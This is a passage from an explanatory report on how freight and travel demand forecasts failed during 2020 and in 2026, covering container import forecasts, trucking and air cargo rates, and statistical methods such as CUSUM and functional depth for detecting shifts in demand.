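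Signs of the rebound had also appeared in August. Baertlein reported Panjiva's finding that imports rose 16% from June to July, the fastest start to a peak shipping season since 2007. Imports of home appliances were 33.8% above July 2019. But total imports were still 3.9% below the previous year, and Gene Seroka, who runs the Port of Los Angeles, called the upturn modest. These figures supported a higher forecast for August, but they could not show that the growth would last until December.

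### More goods, fewer services

Holt (2020) explained that lockdowns had moved consumer spending away from services and travel. Many people who could not travel or eat out bought things for their homes instead. PMSA found that household furnishings accounted for 18.8% of the growth in container tonnage from the Far East between March and November. Toys, games and sports equipment accounted for 12.9%, and phones, televisions and other electronics for 9.3%. PMSA's trade data pointed to goods for people spending more time at home, although numerous reports had blamed port congestion largely on masks and other protective equipment.

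Part of the change that reduced air travel therefore also helped to increase container imports. Anyone who inferred from the collapse in air travel that consumers would buy less of everything would have badly underestimated imports.

Government payments also supported spending. In the January release, Textile World's *The National Retail Federation* (2021), Gold partly credits stimulus for strong retail sales. FloorDaily's *Retail Import Surge Expected to Continue Though Summer* (2021) quotes him crediting both stimulus cheques and the money people had saved by staying at home. He did not estimate how much each contributed. The NRF had been asking Congress for more help for consumers, so it had an interest in saying the payments worked.

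Retail sales held up after the $600 benefit expired, and in August they were 2.6% higher than a year earlier. Like the import forecasts, the NRF's later forecast for the holiday season underestimated consumer spending. The NRF expected sales in November and December to grow by 3.6% to 5.2%, but they grew by 8.3%.

Low inventories made imports rise faster than sales. Hackett said the ratio of retailers' stock to their monthly sales jumped to 1.68 in April, when most shops were closed, then fell to 1.22 in June. Suppose a shop sells 100 chairs a month and likes to keep 150 in stock. If sales rise to 110, it wants 165 in stock, so it orders 125 chairs: 110 to replace those it sells and 15 to build up its stock. If it starts the month with only 122 chairs, it has to order 153, so a 10% increase in sales raises its orders by 53%.

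Retailers had still not caught up on restocking in December, when the National Retail Federation reported that the inventory-to-sales ratio had stayed at about 1.22 since June despite record imports. Goods were leaving shops roughly as fast as they arrived, and the ratio did not show how long that would continue. A fall in imports had also seemed likely because retailers stop placing extra orders once they have restocked, but the ratio gave little reason to think they were nearly finished.

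### Cancelled sailings and full ports

Shipping lines had reduced capacity months earlier. S&P Global (2020) reported dozens of cancelled sailings at the Port of Los Angeles, most of them between March and May. A line with four 10,000 TEU ships but only 30,000 TEU of cargo can cancel one sailing and fill the other three ships. If cargo returns to 40,000 TEU before the line restores the fourth sailing, 10,000 TEU has to wait.

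The lines made most of these cuts before the Tracker's August forecast, so the forecast cannot have caused them. The cuts were also a response to reduced supply, as well as to predictions of weak American demand. Many Chinese factories had not reopened after the Lunar New Year holiday, which left less cargo to carry in early spring.

Cargo returned quickly. The Port of Los Angeles handled a record volume in August and 884,625 TEU in September, 13.3% more than a year earlier. In October the port still expected to handle only about 8.9 million TEU in 2020, 5% less than the year before. By the end of November it had already handled 8.3 million, according to PMSA, including about 890,000 that month.

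By November, demand in Asia was drawing empty containers out of the United States, and PMSA reported that American farm exporters were pleading for some to stay. The NRF's January release described ships backing up at West Coast ports and shortages of shipping space, empty containers and chassis (the trailers that carry containers by road). Some ships skipped Oakland and sailed straight back to Asia from southern California. In November, Oakland's loaded imports rose only 0.9% from a year earlier, compared with 24.6% for the five main West Coast ports together. In February 2021, 25 to 30 ships were waiting to dock at Los Angeles and Long Beach.

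It is unclear how much the cancelled sailings contributed to this. Fewer ships in spring meant fewer chances to return empty containers to Asia, which may have worsened the later shortage. But record imports and sick workers would have strained the ports anyway. The evidence also does not show that ports or shipping lines planned too little capacity because they trusted the Tracker.

Because of the queues, the final import figures may understate demand. Ports can handle a container only after its ship has docked, so the 2.11 million TEU counted in December partly reflects how quickly the ports could work. The August forecast may therefore have underestimated demand by more than the table shows.

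### What these errors are evidence of

Hackett Associates could see its errors more easily than an airline that keeps no record of the customers it turns away. The Tracker doesn't directly control imports, so containers arrived regardless of the forecast, and within about two months the forecasters mostly had the port data they needed to see that their recent forecasts were too low. They were slow to conclude that their forecasts for later months were also too low.

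The missed rebound is a problem for the idea that people can simply take over when a model fails. The forecasters understood lockdowns, stimulus and holiday shopping, information that a model trained only on past volumes would lack. That knowledge also gave them plausible reasons to think the surge was temporary. A revenue management analyst who raises next week's forecast after a busy week must also judge how long the change will last.

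The evidence is limited because it comes from one forecaster in one year. All six August errors were in the same direction, a pattern that statistical alarms can be designed to detect. But the errors are not independent, because missing one lasting increase in demand makes the forecast for every later month too low.

### The early peak of 2026

The Tracker underestimated imports again in 2026, though by much less. Early that year, Hackett expected imports to fall in the first half and said tariff uncertainty made trade forecasting very difficult, according to Mass Market Retailers' *U.S. import cargo volumes set to fall in first half of 2026*. First-half imports rose 1.1%. Importers brought goods in early because temporary US tariffs were due to expire in late July and they expected higher ones to follow. Some also wanted to avoid a July 1 increase in fuel surcharges linked to the war with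 Iran.

The May forecasts come from Gift Shop Magazine (2026), and the figures are again in millions of TEU.

| Month | May report | June report | July report | August report | Actual volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 2.13 | 2.25 | 2.33 | | 2.23 |
| July | 2.20 | 2.19 | 2.47 | 2.21 | 2.30 |
| August | 2.19 | 2.12 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.30 |
| September | 2.08 | 2.06 | 1.99 | 2.16 | 2.28 (estimate) |

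The May forecasts for June, July and August were all 4% to 5% too low. In June, Hackett Associates raised its forecast for that month but lowered those for July, August and September, according to S&P Global's *US retailers forecast early — and brief — peak shipping season* (2026). It had made similar revisions in September 2020, raising its forecasts for the nearest months and cutting those for later ones.

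*U.S. Container Imports Set to Break Pandemic-Era Record Ahead of Tariff Deadline* (Schuler, 2026) reported a forecast made in July of 2.47 million TEU for that month, which would have beaten the May 2022 record of 2.4 million, followed by a drop to 1.99 million in September. July imports did not break the record. The July forecast was 7% too high, and the September forecast was about 13% below the later estimate.

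The forecasters had a better reason to expect a drop than in 2020. A tariff deadline gives importers a clear incentive to ship early, and goods that arrive in June do not need to arrive again in September. By August they thought the peak had probably passed, according to *U.S. Container Import Peak Winds Down After Tariff-Driven Rush* (Schuler, 2026). A month later, Gold admitted in NRF's *Import Cargo's Peak Season Not Over Yet* (2026) that they had expected the season to be mostly over by then. Consumers had kept buying, but bad weather in China and ships avoiding the Panama Canal had also delayed some cargo, so part of the late volume came from the early rush.

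gCaptain's *U.S. Container Imports Slow After Stronger-Than-Expected Summer* (2026) reported in October that August now looked like the busiest month of the year. The Tracker had by then raised its October forecast to 2.25 million TEU, from 1.99 million in July. S&P Global had noted that imports also peaked in summer, not around October, in three of the previous four years. If that continues, forecasters will have to change the seasonal pattern they start from, as well as their estimate of how much cargo will come.

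## How truckload and air cargo planning coped

In late 2020, many importers whose containers had cleared the ports found that the trucking rates they had agreed for the year no longer secured a truck. Air cargo planners were short of space because much of it had been on passenger flights that airlines had stopped operating. In both markets, a planner could forecast freight volume fairly well and still badly misjudge the cost of moving it.

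### How a routing guide works

Large American shippers usually set their trucking rates through an annual auction, as *Reducing uncertainty in freight transportation procurement* (Caplice, 2021) describes. The shipper lists its lanes, or origin-destination pairs, and forecasts the number of loads on each for the coming year. Trucking companies then bid a rate for each lane. The winner becomes the lane's primary carrier, and the losing bidders become backups at the rates they bid. This ranked list of carriers is called the routing guide.

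When a load is ready, the shipper's software offers it to the primary carrier. If that carrier refuses, the software tries each backup in turn. Each backup typically has a couple of hours to answer, according to Convoy's *Contract, Backup, and Spot* (2020), a sales article from a company that matched loads with trucks online. If they all refuse, the shipper goes to the spot market, usually through a broker. Caplice reports that backup rates average about 10% above the primary carrier's, and spot rates 20% to more than 30% above.

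Neither the shipper nor the carrier normally pays a penalty if the loads or the trucks fail to appear. Shippers' volume forecasts can be poor even in ordinary years, and for some shippers, nearly half the lanes they award get few loads or none.

*Predicting and Planning for the Future*, a 2020 master's project at MIT by Sokoloff and Zhang, gives an example of how a carrier's refusal of loads can put a shipper over budget. A shipper sends 1,000 loads a month over 250 miles at a contract rate of $1.40 a mile, so it expects to pay $350,000. The spot rate then rises to $1.95 and the carrier accepts only 70% of the loads. Moving the other 300 at the spot rate brings the bill to $391,250, which is 12% over budget, even though the contract rate and the number of loads are as planned. If the shipper offered the carrier an extra 15 cents a mile and the carrier then took every load, the bill would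 be lower, at $387,500.

The accuracy of an annual trucking budget therefore depends partly on spot rates staying close to contract rates. In 21 months of one large shipper's data, Sokoloff and Zhang found a correlation of -0.94 between the spot rate and the share of loads that carriers accepted.

### Rates and rejections in 2020

The trade news and data company FreightWaves publishes an index of the tender rejection rate, which is normally about 5% or 6%. FreightWaves' *The freight-rollercoaster continues for trucking* (2020) reported that the index passed 19% in March, when shoppers were stockpiling, then fell to 2.5% in early May, its lowest value since it began in 2018. By July it was above 16% again. Carriers refused roughly one load in four from mid-August, according to FreightWaves' *Tender rejections reclaim their all-time high*. FreightWaves' *Outbound tender volumes rebound post-Thanksgiving*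 (2020) reported a record 28.46% on Black Friday. The index was still at 23% in early January.

Spot rates followed a similar path. The usual benchmark is the rate for dry vans (ordinary enclosed trailers) on the online marketplace run by the freight data company DAT. Croke (2020), a DAT analyst, put the low point at $1.32 a mile on May 1, excluding fuel. By August the monthly average had reached a record $2.02 and passed the average contract rate for the first time since January 2018, according to FleetOwner's *DAT Volume Index* (2020). It reached $2.25 in December, 70% above the May low, in the fifth straight month of spot rates above contract rates (DAT, 2021).

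Growth in total freight explains little of this. By Caplice's figures, dry van loads rose only 5% from 2019 to 2020, but loads at spot rates rose 47% while those at contract rates rose 1%. The problem was that demand had shifted from industrial to retail freight. MIT CTL's *Spot market and volume gains are evident in May's DAT Truckload Volume* (2020) reports that Caplice said in June that industrial volumes were down 50% and retail volumes up 10%. A truck that used to deliver to a grocery warehouse and pick up its next load at a nearby factory might now have to drive home empty, so its owner had less reason to accept the old rate for the outward trip.

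FreightWaves expected rejections to level off at 25% to 30%, because shippers would have to agree to higher contract rates. Contract rates adjust slowly. Caplice found that they have historically peaked about nine months after spot rates, and that an annual auction takes a median of 16 weeks to prepare, run and put into effect. In March 2021 the average contract rate was $2.60 a mile including fuel, still 7 cents below the spot rate, according to DAT (2021).

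### A spot-rate forecast made in spring 2020

Sokoloff and Zhang built their model to warn shippers about such swings a year ahead, and finished it in May 2020. It uses five monthly series that start in January 2009: the spot rate excluding fuel, the number of loads per truck on DAT's marketplace, US producer prices, export prices for crops, and a composite of leading economic indicators. The model is a vector autoregression, with one equation for each series that predicts next month's value from the last five months of all five series, adjusting for the time of year and a long-term trend. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own predictions as inputs, so an early error carries forward.

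They tested it by training on data up to a certain month, forecasting the next twelve, and comparing the results with actual rates. They did this 11 times for periods between April 2014 and March 2020. The average error was 6.57%, and the lowest, 1.96%, came from the test that ended in March 2020.

These tests were probably easier than real forecasting. The researchers chose their variables from 56 candidates before splitting the data into training and test periods, so the choice may have benefited from data that a forecaster at the time would not have had. The test years also overlapped. Errors were larger than the average when the market changed direction, at 10.66% in the year from April 2017, when rates spiked, and 17.45% in the year from April 2015.

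The table compares their forecasts for 2020 with DAT's rates, in dollars per mile excluding fuel. The actual figures for April to July are estimates, made by subtracting a 20-cent fuel surcharge from the published averages.

| 2020 | Long-range forecast | Short-range forecast | Actual rate | Long-range error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 1.68 | 1.60 | about 1.43 | 17% too high |
| May | 1.77 | 1.56 | about 1.38 | 28% too high |
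| June | 1.81 | 1.62 | about 1.60 | 13% too high |
| July | 1.69 | 1.59 | about 1.83 | 8% too low |
| August | 1.44 | 1.55 | 2.02 | 29% too low |
| September | 1.42 | 1.60 | 2.18 | 35% too low |
| October | 1.26 | | 2.21 | 43% too low |

The long-range model predicted that rates would peak in June and reach their low in October, but they hit their low in May and, as DAT (2020) reported, set a record in October. The model's average error over these seven months was about 25%, nearly four times the average in the tests and worse than in any test year. Assuming that March's rate would continue would have given an error of about 17%.

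Sokoloff and Zhang expected rates to recover in early 2021 from that October low. Rates did rise then, but from a far higher level. They slipped to $2.12 in January, according to DAT (2021), and in mid-March FleetOwner reported a record weekly average of $2.40.

The researchers warned that an event such as COVID-19 might take up to two months to affect their model's forecast, because all the inputs except the spot rate came out weeks late. To cover that delay, they added a short-range model that uses only past spot rates. In a summary of the project, Sokoloff and Zhang said the short-range model captured immediate disturbances such as COVID-19. However, it predicted about $1.60 for every month, and its June forecast was almost exactly right only because the actual rate happened to pass that level in June as it rose.

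Late data can't fully explain the errors, because the long-range forecast was least accurate in October. The model had learned from eleven years of data how trucking rates moved with the wider economy, and FreightWaves wrote in July that some of those relationships had broken down. Unemployment was 11.1% in June, yet trucks were filling up because spending had shifted from services to goods.

The error mattered because Sokoloff and Zhang also advised shippers on how to act on the forecast. When spot rates look likely to fall, they suggested, a shipper can leave part of its freight, often 5% to 10%, out of its contracts and move it at spot rates. A shipper that did so for October 2020 would have budgeted $1.26 a mile for that freight and paid about $2.21.

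### Convoy's claim, and prices that change every day

Convoy gave a much more positive account of automated forecasting. Its chief product officer, Ziad Ismail, said its routing, pricing and availability models "still worked as intended" during the pandemic, apart from some additional volatility. He added that Convoy had increased capacity by more than 50% in March to meet spikes in demand. His remarks appeared in *How machine learning improves the efficiency of freight operations*, an article that FreightWaves published jointly with Convoy, which was selling the service that the models ran.

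The supporting evidence is thin. In its May 2020 sales article, Convoy said that it had accepted more than 95% of the loads shippers offered it, even in tight markets, and that its on-time record had improved during the crisis. It gave no dates for the acceptance rate and no figures for the on-time record. If the 95% figure applies to March, Convoy was refusing fewer than one load in 20 when carriers across the market were refusing nearly one in five.

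But a broker can accept every load and still price them badly. If it charges shippers $1.60 a mile and pays trucking companies $1.90, it loses 30 cents a mile on each load. Judging Convoy's pricing model would require comparing its predicted truck costs with what it actually paid, and Convoy did not publish those figures.

Convoy also chose freight that suited its software. On The Freight Pod's *The Convoy Story + Pending Market Concerns*, Ryan Soskin, an early employee, described building a team to price contracts and said the company had learned which types of freight to avoid. Zach Knobel, who later led sales to large shippers, said Convoy did not really compete for sudden surges when a shipper needs rescuing. Models that worked on the freight Convoy chose might have done worse on the rest of the market.

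Convoy shut down in October 2023. According to FreightWaves' *Convoy's tech focus may have obscured importance of human element* (2023), sources said the company had struggled to work out its costs and price its services profitably, and one executive said it had done little better than break even when rates were relatively high. These accounts make the 2020 claim harder to accept but don't disprove it. By 2023, freight rates had collapsed, borrowing had become expensive, and large customers took up to 120 days to pay.

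A model fed with daily prices should still adapt faster than an annual contract. Suppose a broker's model estimates that a truck will cost $1.50 a mile. If nobody takes the load at that price, the broker raises its offer to $1.60 and then to $1.70, when a carrier accepts. By evening the model has a new price to learn from, and the broker has lost a few hours and 20 cents a mile on one load. A shipper that made the same mistake in its annual auction would face rejections until it negotiated a new rate. Convoy's chief executive, Dan Lewis, also argued in FreightWaves' *Having navigated 2020, Convoy positions itself for the future* that the industry could adapt because freight is always volatile. If so, a pricing model's training data would already include many sharp moves, though not from the same causes.

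DAT's short-term forecasts offer some support. After April's rates came in, the forecasts showed prices rising, FleetOwner reported, and they still did at the end of May, according to DAT (2020). June's average rate was 21 cents above May's, DAT reported. DAT sells these forecasts too, but it published them before the results were known. However, they extended only a few weeks ahead. In the autumn, DAT expected rates to fall from their peak after the New Year. They fell in January but set new records in March.

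Daily pricing could not protect Convoy from the risk over that longer horizon either, because most of its freight was under contract. Even if its software estimated the cost of a truck exactly that morning, Convoy could still be bound by a price it had offered a shipper months before.

Some shippers added new contract rates more often. Caplice describes one that added at least 100 to its routing guide in each of 44 weeks in 2020, though it did so in fewer than 20 weeks a year over the previous four years. He also recommends contracts whose rates follow a market index. Both approaches reduce how far ahead anyone has to forecast, but they make budgets less predictable. Caplice is an MIT researcher and also chief scientist at DAT, which sells the market data that index-linked contracts need, but the long delay between spot and contract rates supports his case.

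### Air cargo without passenger flights

Before 2020, cargo planners could estimate next month's hold space largely from the passenger timetable and concentrate on forecasting demand. When airlines grounded their passenger fleets, that space disappeared for reasons unrelated to cargo.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reported that cargo traffic in April 2020 was 27.7% lower than in April 2019, while cargo capacity was 42% lower. On international routes, capacity in passenger holds fell 75%, which airlines only partly offset by using freighters more, raising freighter capacity by 15%. Because capacity fell more than traffic, the share of cargo space in use rose by 11.5 percentage points, to 58%.

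Suppose a route normally has 400 tonnes of space a week, with 240 in passenger holds and 160 on freighters, and customers send 280 tonnes. A planner correctly predicts that demand will fall by a quarter, to 210 tonnes. If space stayed at 400 tonnes, aircraft would be about half full and rates would probably fall. But if passenger holds lose 75% of their space and freighters gain 15%, only 244 tonnes of space remain. Aircraft would be 86% full, and customers might have to bid against each other for space on the busiest days.

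Air cargo traffic fell 10.6% in 2020 and capacity fell 23.3%, according to IATA, which said the shortage of capacity had helped raise what airlines earned for carrying cargo. Trucking had the opposite imbalance in April, when loads disappeared but the trucks remained, and spot rates fell. A planner who took low trucking rates that month as a sign of low air freight rates would have been wrong.

High cargo rates also changed how airlines decided which flights to operate. Some flew passenger aircraft without passengers, carrying freight in the hold and sometimes on the seats, because the cargo alone could cover the cost of the trip. The cargo space these flights added depended on cargo rates, so planners could no longer forecast space and rates separately.

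## Detecting that demand has changed

An operator who suspects that a forecast has stopped working needs to know whether the inputs have changed, whether the forecast is now wrong, and whether the change will last. Each question requires different evidence. A closed border changes the inputs at once, and a run of large errors shows that the forecast is wrong, but neither shows when the border will reopen.

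In March 2020, news of border closures showed that travel had changed before the booking data could. Suppose a June flight normally averages one booking a week in March. If bookings arrive at random, about 37% of weeks will have none even in a normal year. An analyst relying only on bookings would have to see three empty weeks in a row before the probability of that happening in a normal year fell to 5%.

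Airlines also knew about some changes because they had made them. Vinod reports in *Airline revenue planning and the COVID-19 pandemic* that in December 2019 eight US airlines were scheduling, on average, 98% of the capacity they had published for that month in September. The same average for December 2020 was 56%. A monitor that tracks total bookings would raise an alarm after a cut like that even if demand for the remaining flights held steady, so it has to allow for the number of seats on sale.

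### What raised the alarm in 2020

There appears to be no public record of an airline or freight forecasting system that automatically alerted staff to the change in demand in early 2020. Vinod proposed that airlines continuously monitor measures such as market share, revenue per seat and forecast error, and alert staff when one crosses a set threshold. In early 2021, he wrote that no such process existed at scale in the industry and that nobody had yet tried his version in practice.

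The basic technology for alerts was old, so some systems may have sent alerts that nobody wrote about. SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model*, a help page for planning software, describes a "tracking signal", which is the sum of the signed forecast errors divided by the average size of an error. If the signal passes a set limit, the software sends the planner a message to check the forecast model.

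A signal of this kind can be slow when the change is very large. Suppose forecasts normally miss by 8 units a week, and demand suddenly drops to 80 units below forecast. The smoothed average error rises along with the error total. If the latest week has a weight of 0.3 in the average and the total starts at zero, the signal is 2.7 in the first week, 3.6 in the second and 4.3 in the third. With a limit of 4, the planner gets no alert until week three. A bigger drop would not trigger the alert sooner, because it would also raise the average error.

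### Finding an unusual flight among normal ones

Rennie and colleagues designed a detector to help analysts find individual flights or trains with unusual demand. It examines the whole booking curve because a flight's current number of bookings can be ordinary even when they accumulated in an unusual pattern.

The method uses a measure called functional depth to rank booking curves by how central they are. Among 500 flights observed forty days before departure, the flight with the third-fewest bookings has a depth of 3/500, or 0.006, while a flight in the middle has a depth of about 0.5. A curve's depth is a weighted average of these values over the booking period, with more weight on the times when ordinary flights differ most from one another. A flight whose bookings stay among the highest or lowest has a very low depth.

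A flight still on sale has only part of a curve, so the researchers extend it to departure with ARIMA, a standard statistical model that predicts a series from its own past values and errors. They didn't use the RM system's forecast because it draws on similar past flights, which could make an unusual flight look normal, and they wanted to amplify the differences.

To set a threshold, the program then draws 1,000 new samples from the curves, picking central curves more often so that outliers rarely get in, and adds some random noise. It finds the depth below which the lowest 1% of curves fall in each sample, and uses the median of those 1,000 depths as the threshold. The program flags and removes every flight at or below the threshold, recalculates the depths of the rest, and repeats until it finds no more.

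The researchers tested the detector on a simulated service with 200 seats and seven fares from €400 to €175. Leisure customers tended to book early and business customers late. Demand averaged 240 customers with a standard deviation of about 15. The researchers made 5% of the 500 booking curves outliers by raising or lowering average demand by 12.5% or 25%, to 180, 210, 270 or 300 customers. Each method's score is the average of the share of outliers it flagged and the share of normal flights it didn't flag, so a method that flags nothing scores 0.5.

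The table shows the scores for detection in hindsight.

| Method | 25% fall | 12.5% fall | 12.5% rise | 25% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower limits on bookings at each date | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Clustering of similar curves | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Functional depth | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Functional depth with extrapolation | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Even a score of 0.93 can mean many false alarms, because unusual flights are rare. If the detector classified 93% of both unusual and normal flights correctly, it would flag 23 of the 25 unusual ones but also 33 of the 475 normal ones. The score also drops for small changes, to about 0.75 at best for a 5% shift and close to 0.5 for a 1% shift.

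Extrapolation adds little once the booking period is over, but it helps while there is still time to act. Flags were most informative about 16 booking intervals before departure with extrapolation, compared with 9 without it. Every method did badly at the very start of the booking period. Rennie and colleagues conclude that at that stage an airline needs analysts or outside information, as it did in March 2020.

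They also simulated how much revenue an airline gains by replacing the wrong forecast with the right one. They set booking limits using either EMSR-b, the common heuristic described earlier, or a version of it adjusted for customers who buy the cheapest fare open to them. The figures are averages over three levels of forecast demand, from 10% below capacity to 50% above it.

| Change in revenue after correcting the forecast | 25% fall | 12.5% fall | 12.5% rise | 25% rise |
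|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMSR-b | +7.5% | +3.6% | -2.5% | -4.2% |
| Adjusted EMSR-b | +6.9% | +4.4% | +3.3% | +7.4% |

Correcting a forecast that was too low reduced revenue under ordinary EMSR-b, a heuristic for allocating seats among fares. EMSR-b already reserves too many seats for high fares, and a low forecast offsets that. An airline can therefore detect a rise in demand, correct its forecast and still lose revenue if its optimiser is biased.

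The gains also depend on how forecast demand compares with capacity. When forecast demand was 10% below capacity, correcting for a 25% fall raised revenue by 0.1% under EMSR-b and 2.3% under the adjusted version. When forecast demand was 50% above capacity, the gains were 12.2% and 16.2%. A perfect detector would therefore have added little revenue on the emptiest flights of 2020. All these figures are best cases, because the simulated airline moves straight to the correct forecast, while a real analyst who receives an alert still has to work out how much to change the forecast.

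The researchers then ran the detector on 1,387 booking curves from Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company. The curves covered one daily departure on one stretch of line, starting 91 days before travel. After adjustments for the day of the week and for booking periods shortened by timetable changes, the detector flagged 66 trains, or about 5%. Public holidays and other known events explained 30 of them, but a calendar would not have caught the other 36. The company's experts said in hindsight that most of the flagged trains would have benefited from a correction. Nobody had labelled the unusual trains beforehand, so the test cannot show how many the detector missed.

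### When every flight changes at once

The detector compares flights with one another, so it works only if most of them are normal. If all 500 flights lose 80% of their bookings in the same week, the flight third from the bottom stays there, and its depth is still 0.006. The detector would flag about as many flights as it did the week before. If one route kept its usual demand because people were flying home on it, that route would be the outlier.

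Adding older flights to the comparison helps only for a while. Suppose the sample has 500 flights from 2019 and 100 from April 2020, and every 2020 flight has fewer bookings than any from 2019. A typical 2020 flight ranks about 50th from the bottom, so its depth is about 50/600, or 0.08, the same as that of the 50th-busiest flight of 2019. The measure uses only ranks, so an 80% fall in bookings gives a flight the same depth as a fall just large enough to put it at the bottom.

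Rennie and colleagues did not design the method for this situation. Their simulation drew all normal demand from one fixed distribution and varied the share of outliers only between 1% and 10%. *Detecting outlying demand in multi-leg bookings for transportation networks* (Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up on railway networks, explicitly assumes that outliers do not affect the entire network. To detect a regime shift, an airline needs to compare current flights with a baseline that does not move with them, such as its own earlier forecast.

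### Adding up forecast errors

The usual way to monitor a forecast against its results is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total of forecast errors and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. Several moderate errors in the same direction can therefore trigger the alarm even if one alone would not.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the formulas. Let y be this week's error divided by its usual standard deviation. One total tracks results above the forecast and another tracks results below it:

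high total = max(0, previous high total + y − k)

low total = max(0, previous low total − y − k)

The allowance, k, absorbs ordinary variation, and the totals cannot fall below zero. Either total triggers an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, h. The chapter recommends setting k to half the size of the shift that the operator wants to detect quickly, so an allowance of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

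Suppose a route normally has 100 bookings a week with a standard deviation of 10, the allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 5. If bookings fall to 20, the error is 8 standard deviations and the low total passes the threshold in the first week, reaching 7.5. If they fall to 80, the total rises by 1.5 a week and passes the threshold in week four, when it reaches 6.

| Weekly demand | Recorded bookings | Error in standard deviations | Added to the total each week | Alarm |
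|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | -8 | 7.5 | Week 1 |
| 80 | 80 | -2 | 1.5 | Week 4 |
| 130, all fares open | 130 | +3 | 2.5 | Week 3 |
| 130, limits hold sales at 105 | 105 | +0.5 | 0 | Never |

Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov (2025), in *Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors*, argue for monitoring forecast errors instead of the raw data. A detector that works on raw bookings would first have to learn that they rise before every holiday. A good forecast already accounts for that rise, so its errors should show little pattern until something changes. The approach works with any forecaster, including a human expert. The researchers also monitor squared errors to detect when results become more variable even though the forecast is still right on average.

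The researchers tested both versions of the detector on parcel forecasts for one Royal Mail delivery office in Britain. They used forecast errors from July to October 2020 as the baseline, then fed in later errors day by day. Both detectors raised an alarm on December 2, which they took to be the start of the Christmas peak. The test was run afterwards, so it does not show that Royal Mail had a working alarm in 2020. A Christmas rush is also far more predictable than a pandemic. In a second test, on the share of English emergency admissions related to gallstones, the detectors took two and four months to detect a change in trend. A method that refits a seasonal model after each possible change would have needed at least 24 months of new data.

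A forecast that adapts quickly can prevent the alarm. With exponential smoothing, each new forecast moves part of the way towards the latest result. Suppose bookings fall from 100 to 80 and the forecast closes 20% of the gap each week. The errors are 20, 16, 12.8 and so on, and the low total peaks at 4.4 in week seven, below the alarm threshold of 5. If the forecast closes only 10% of the gap each week, the alarm comes in week five.

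Grundy and colleagues point out that an operator may not want an alarm about a model that has already adjusted. But an airline may still need to know that the market changed, for example to decide whether those weeks belong in next year's seasonal history. To detect the change, it can run CUSUM on a second forecast frozen at an earlier date.

### How booking limits hide a recovery

The last row of the table above is the dangerous case for an airline, because demand has risen by 30% but booking limits hold recorded sales at 105, only half a standard deviation above forecast. The allowance cancels that excess every week, so the total stays at zero and the rise goes undetected. Booking limits do not hide a fall in demand in this way, because sales cannot exceed demand.

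CUSUM also misses the change in demand on the rebound flight described earlier, because the recorded error was zero, and making the detector more sensitive does not help. In the example with 105 sales, a more sensitive detector does help. An allowance of 0.25 would produce an alarm, though only in week 21, and would also cause more false alarms from ordinary variation.

Rennie and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their simulation. The method that sets limits on bookings at each date scored 0.77 for a 25% fall in demand but only 0.65 for a 25% rise. Functional depth did about equally well in both directions because it uses the whole booking curve, including the early part, where a flight with unusually high demand stands out before its cheap fares close.

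An airline can use the same idea more simply by recording when each fare class closes. A class limited to 105 bookings a week stays open all week at the usual demand of 100, but closes on the sixth day if demand rises to 130. Bookings rise only from 100 to 105, but the early closure shows that demand has gone up.

Vinod suggests another warning sign, the displacement rate, which is the number of customers turned away from a fare class divided by the total demand for it. The rate should be lowest in the most expensive class and rise towards the cheapest, since an airline that has to refuse people should refuse those who pay least. On the rebound flight, the airline turned away 32 of 40 high-fare customers (80%) while selling 92 cheap seats. But an airline has to estimate how many people it turned away, usually from older bookings, so the warning may fail for the same reason as the forecast.

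Researchers who study stock control face a similar problem when a shop sells out. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) notes that the amount of hidden demand depends on how much the shop stocked in the past. Much of the earlier research assumes that shops vary their stock to learn about demand, but many retailers set a policy from old sales data and don't change it.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Restart*, developed a method that compares the distribution of demand at different times and, if it has changed, discards the older data and starts learning again. One version works when a shop sees only its sales, not its full demand. The researchers proved that over T periods with at most S abrupt changes, the extra cost of not knowing demand in advance grows no faster than roughly the square root of S × T, so quadrupling the number of changes doubles the bound.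 The methods also beat existing ones on real data, including demand for COVID-19 tests.

The method sets the stock level itself, so it can gather information as it goes. An airline could do something equivalent by leaving a cheap fare class open longer on a few flights and seeing how many people buy. If 10 people take $150 seats that would otherwise have sold for $300, the airline loses $1,500, so it would want to limit the test to a small share of flights. Nested fares and connecting passengers also make the airline's problem harder than the shop's.

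Booking limits probably hid little demand in spring 2020, when bid prices were near zero. The risk of hidden demand grew as flights filled up again, and it grew sooner where airlines manually kept cheap fare classes closed.

### Searches as an early signal

Flight searches can reveal demand that bookings miss. People usually search before they book, and the search is recorded even if they find the cheap fare closed and give up. In spring 2020, PROS's *The Signals that Will Point to Airline Industry Recovery* listed search activity, economic conditions and surveys of travellers' attitudes among the data that airlines could watch for an upturn. PROS gave no figures for how far ahead of bookings the searches ran.

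Searches are better at showing the direction of demand than its level. Suppose 1,000 searches normally lead to 50 bookings. During a lockdown, 1,000 people may search for the same route to find out whether flights are still running, and only 10 of them book. A forecaster that kept the old ratio of bookings to searches would predict 50 bookings, five times the actual number. The ratio has gone through a regime shift too, so an airline has to monitor it as it would a forecast.

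If searches double while bookings stay flat, either the booking limits are holding sales down or more people are looking without buying. Checking whether the cheap fare classes were open at the time would help distinguish the two. If they were open and bookings still didn't rise, the extra searches probably came from people who didn't intend to buy.

### False alarms and delay

A lower threshold catches changes sooner but produces more false alarms. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average waiting times for the settings used above. If nothing has changed, there is one false alarm every 465 observations, or about every nine years with weekly data. A shift of half a standard deviation takes 38 weeks to detect on average, a shift of one takes about 10, and a shift of two takes 4. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm when a single result is more than three standard deviations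 from the forecast, takes 155, 44 and 6 weeks for the same shifts. The simpler rule is slightly faster for very large shifts, so many operators run both.

Settings that produce one false alarm in nine years for a single forecast would produce more than 20 a week for an airline monitoring 10,000 routes and departure times. Analysts who check 20 alarms and find nothing may stop reading them.

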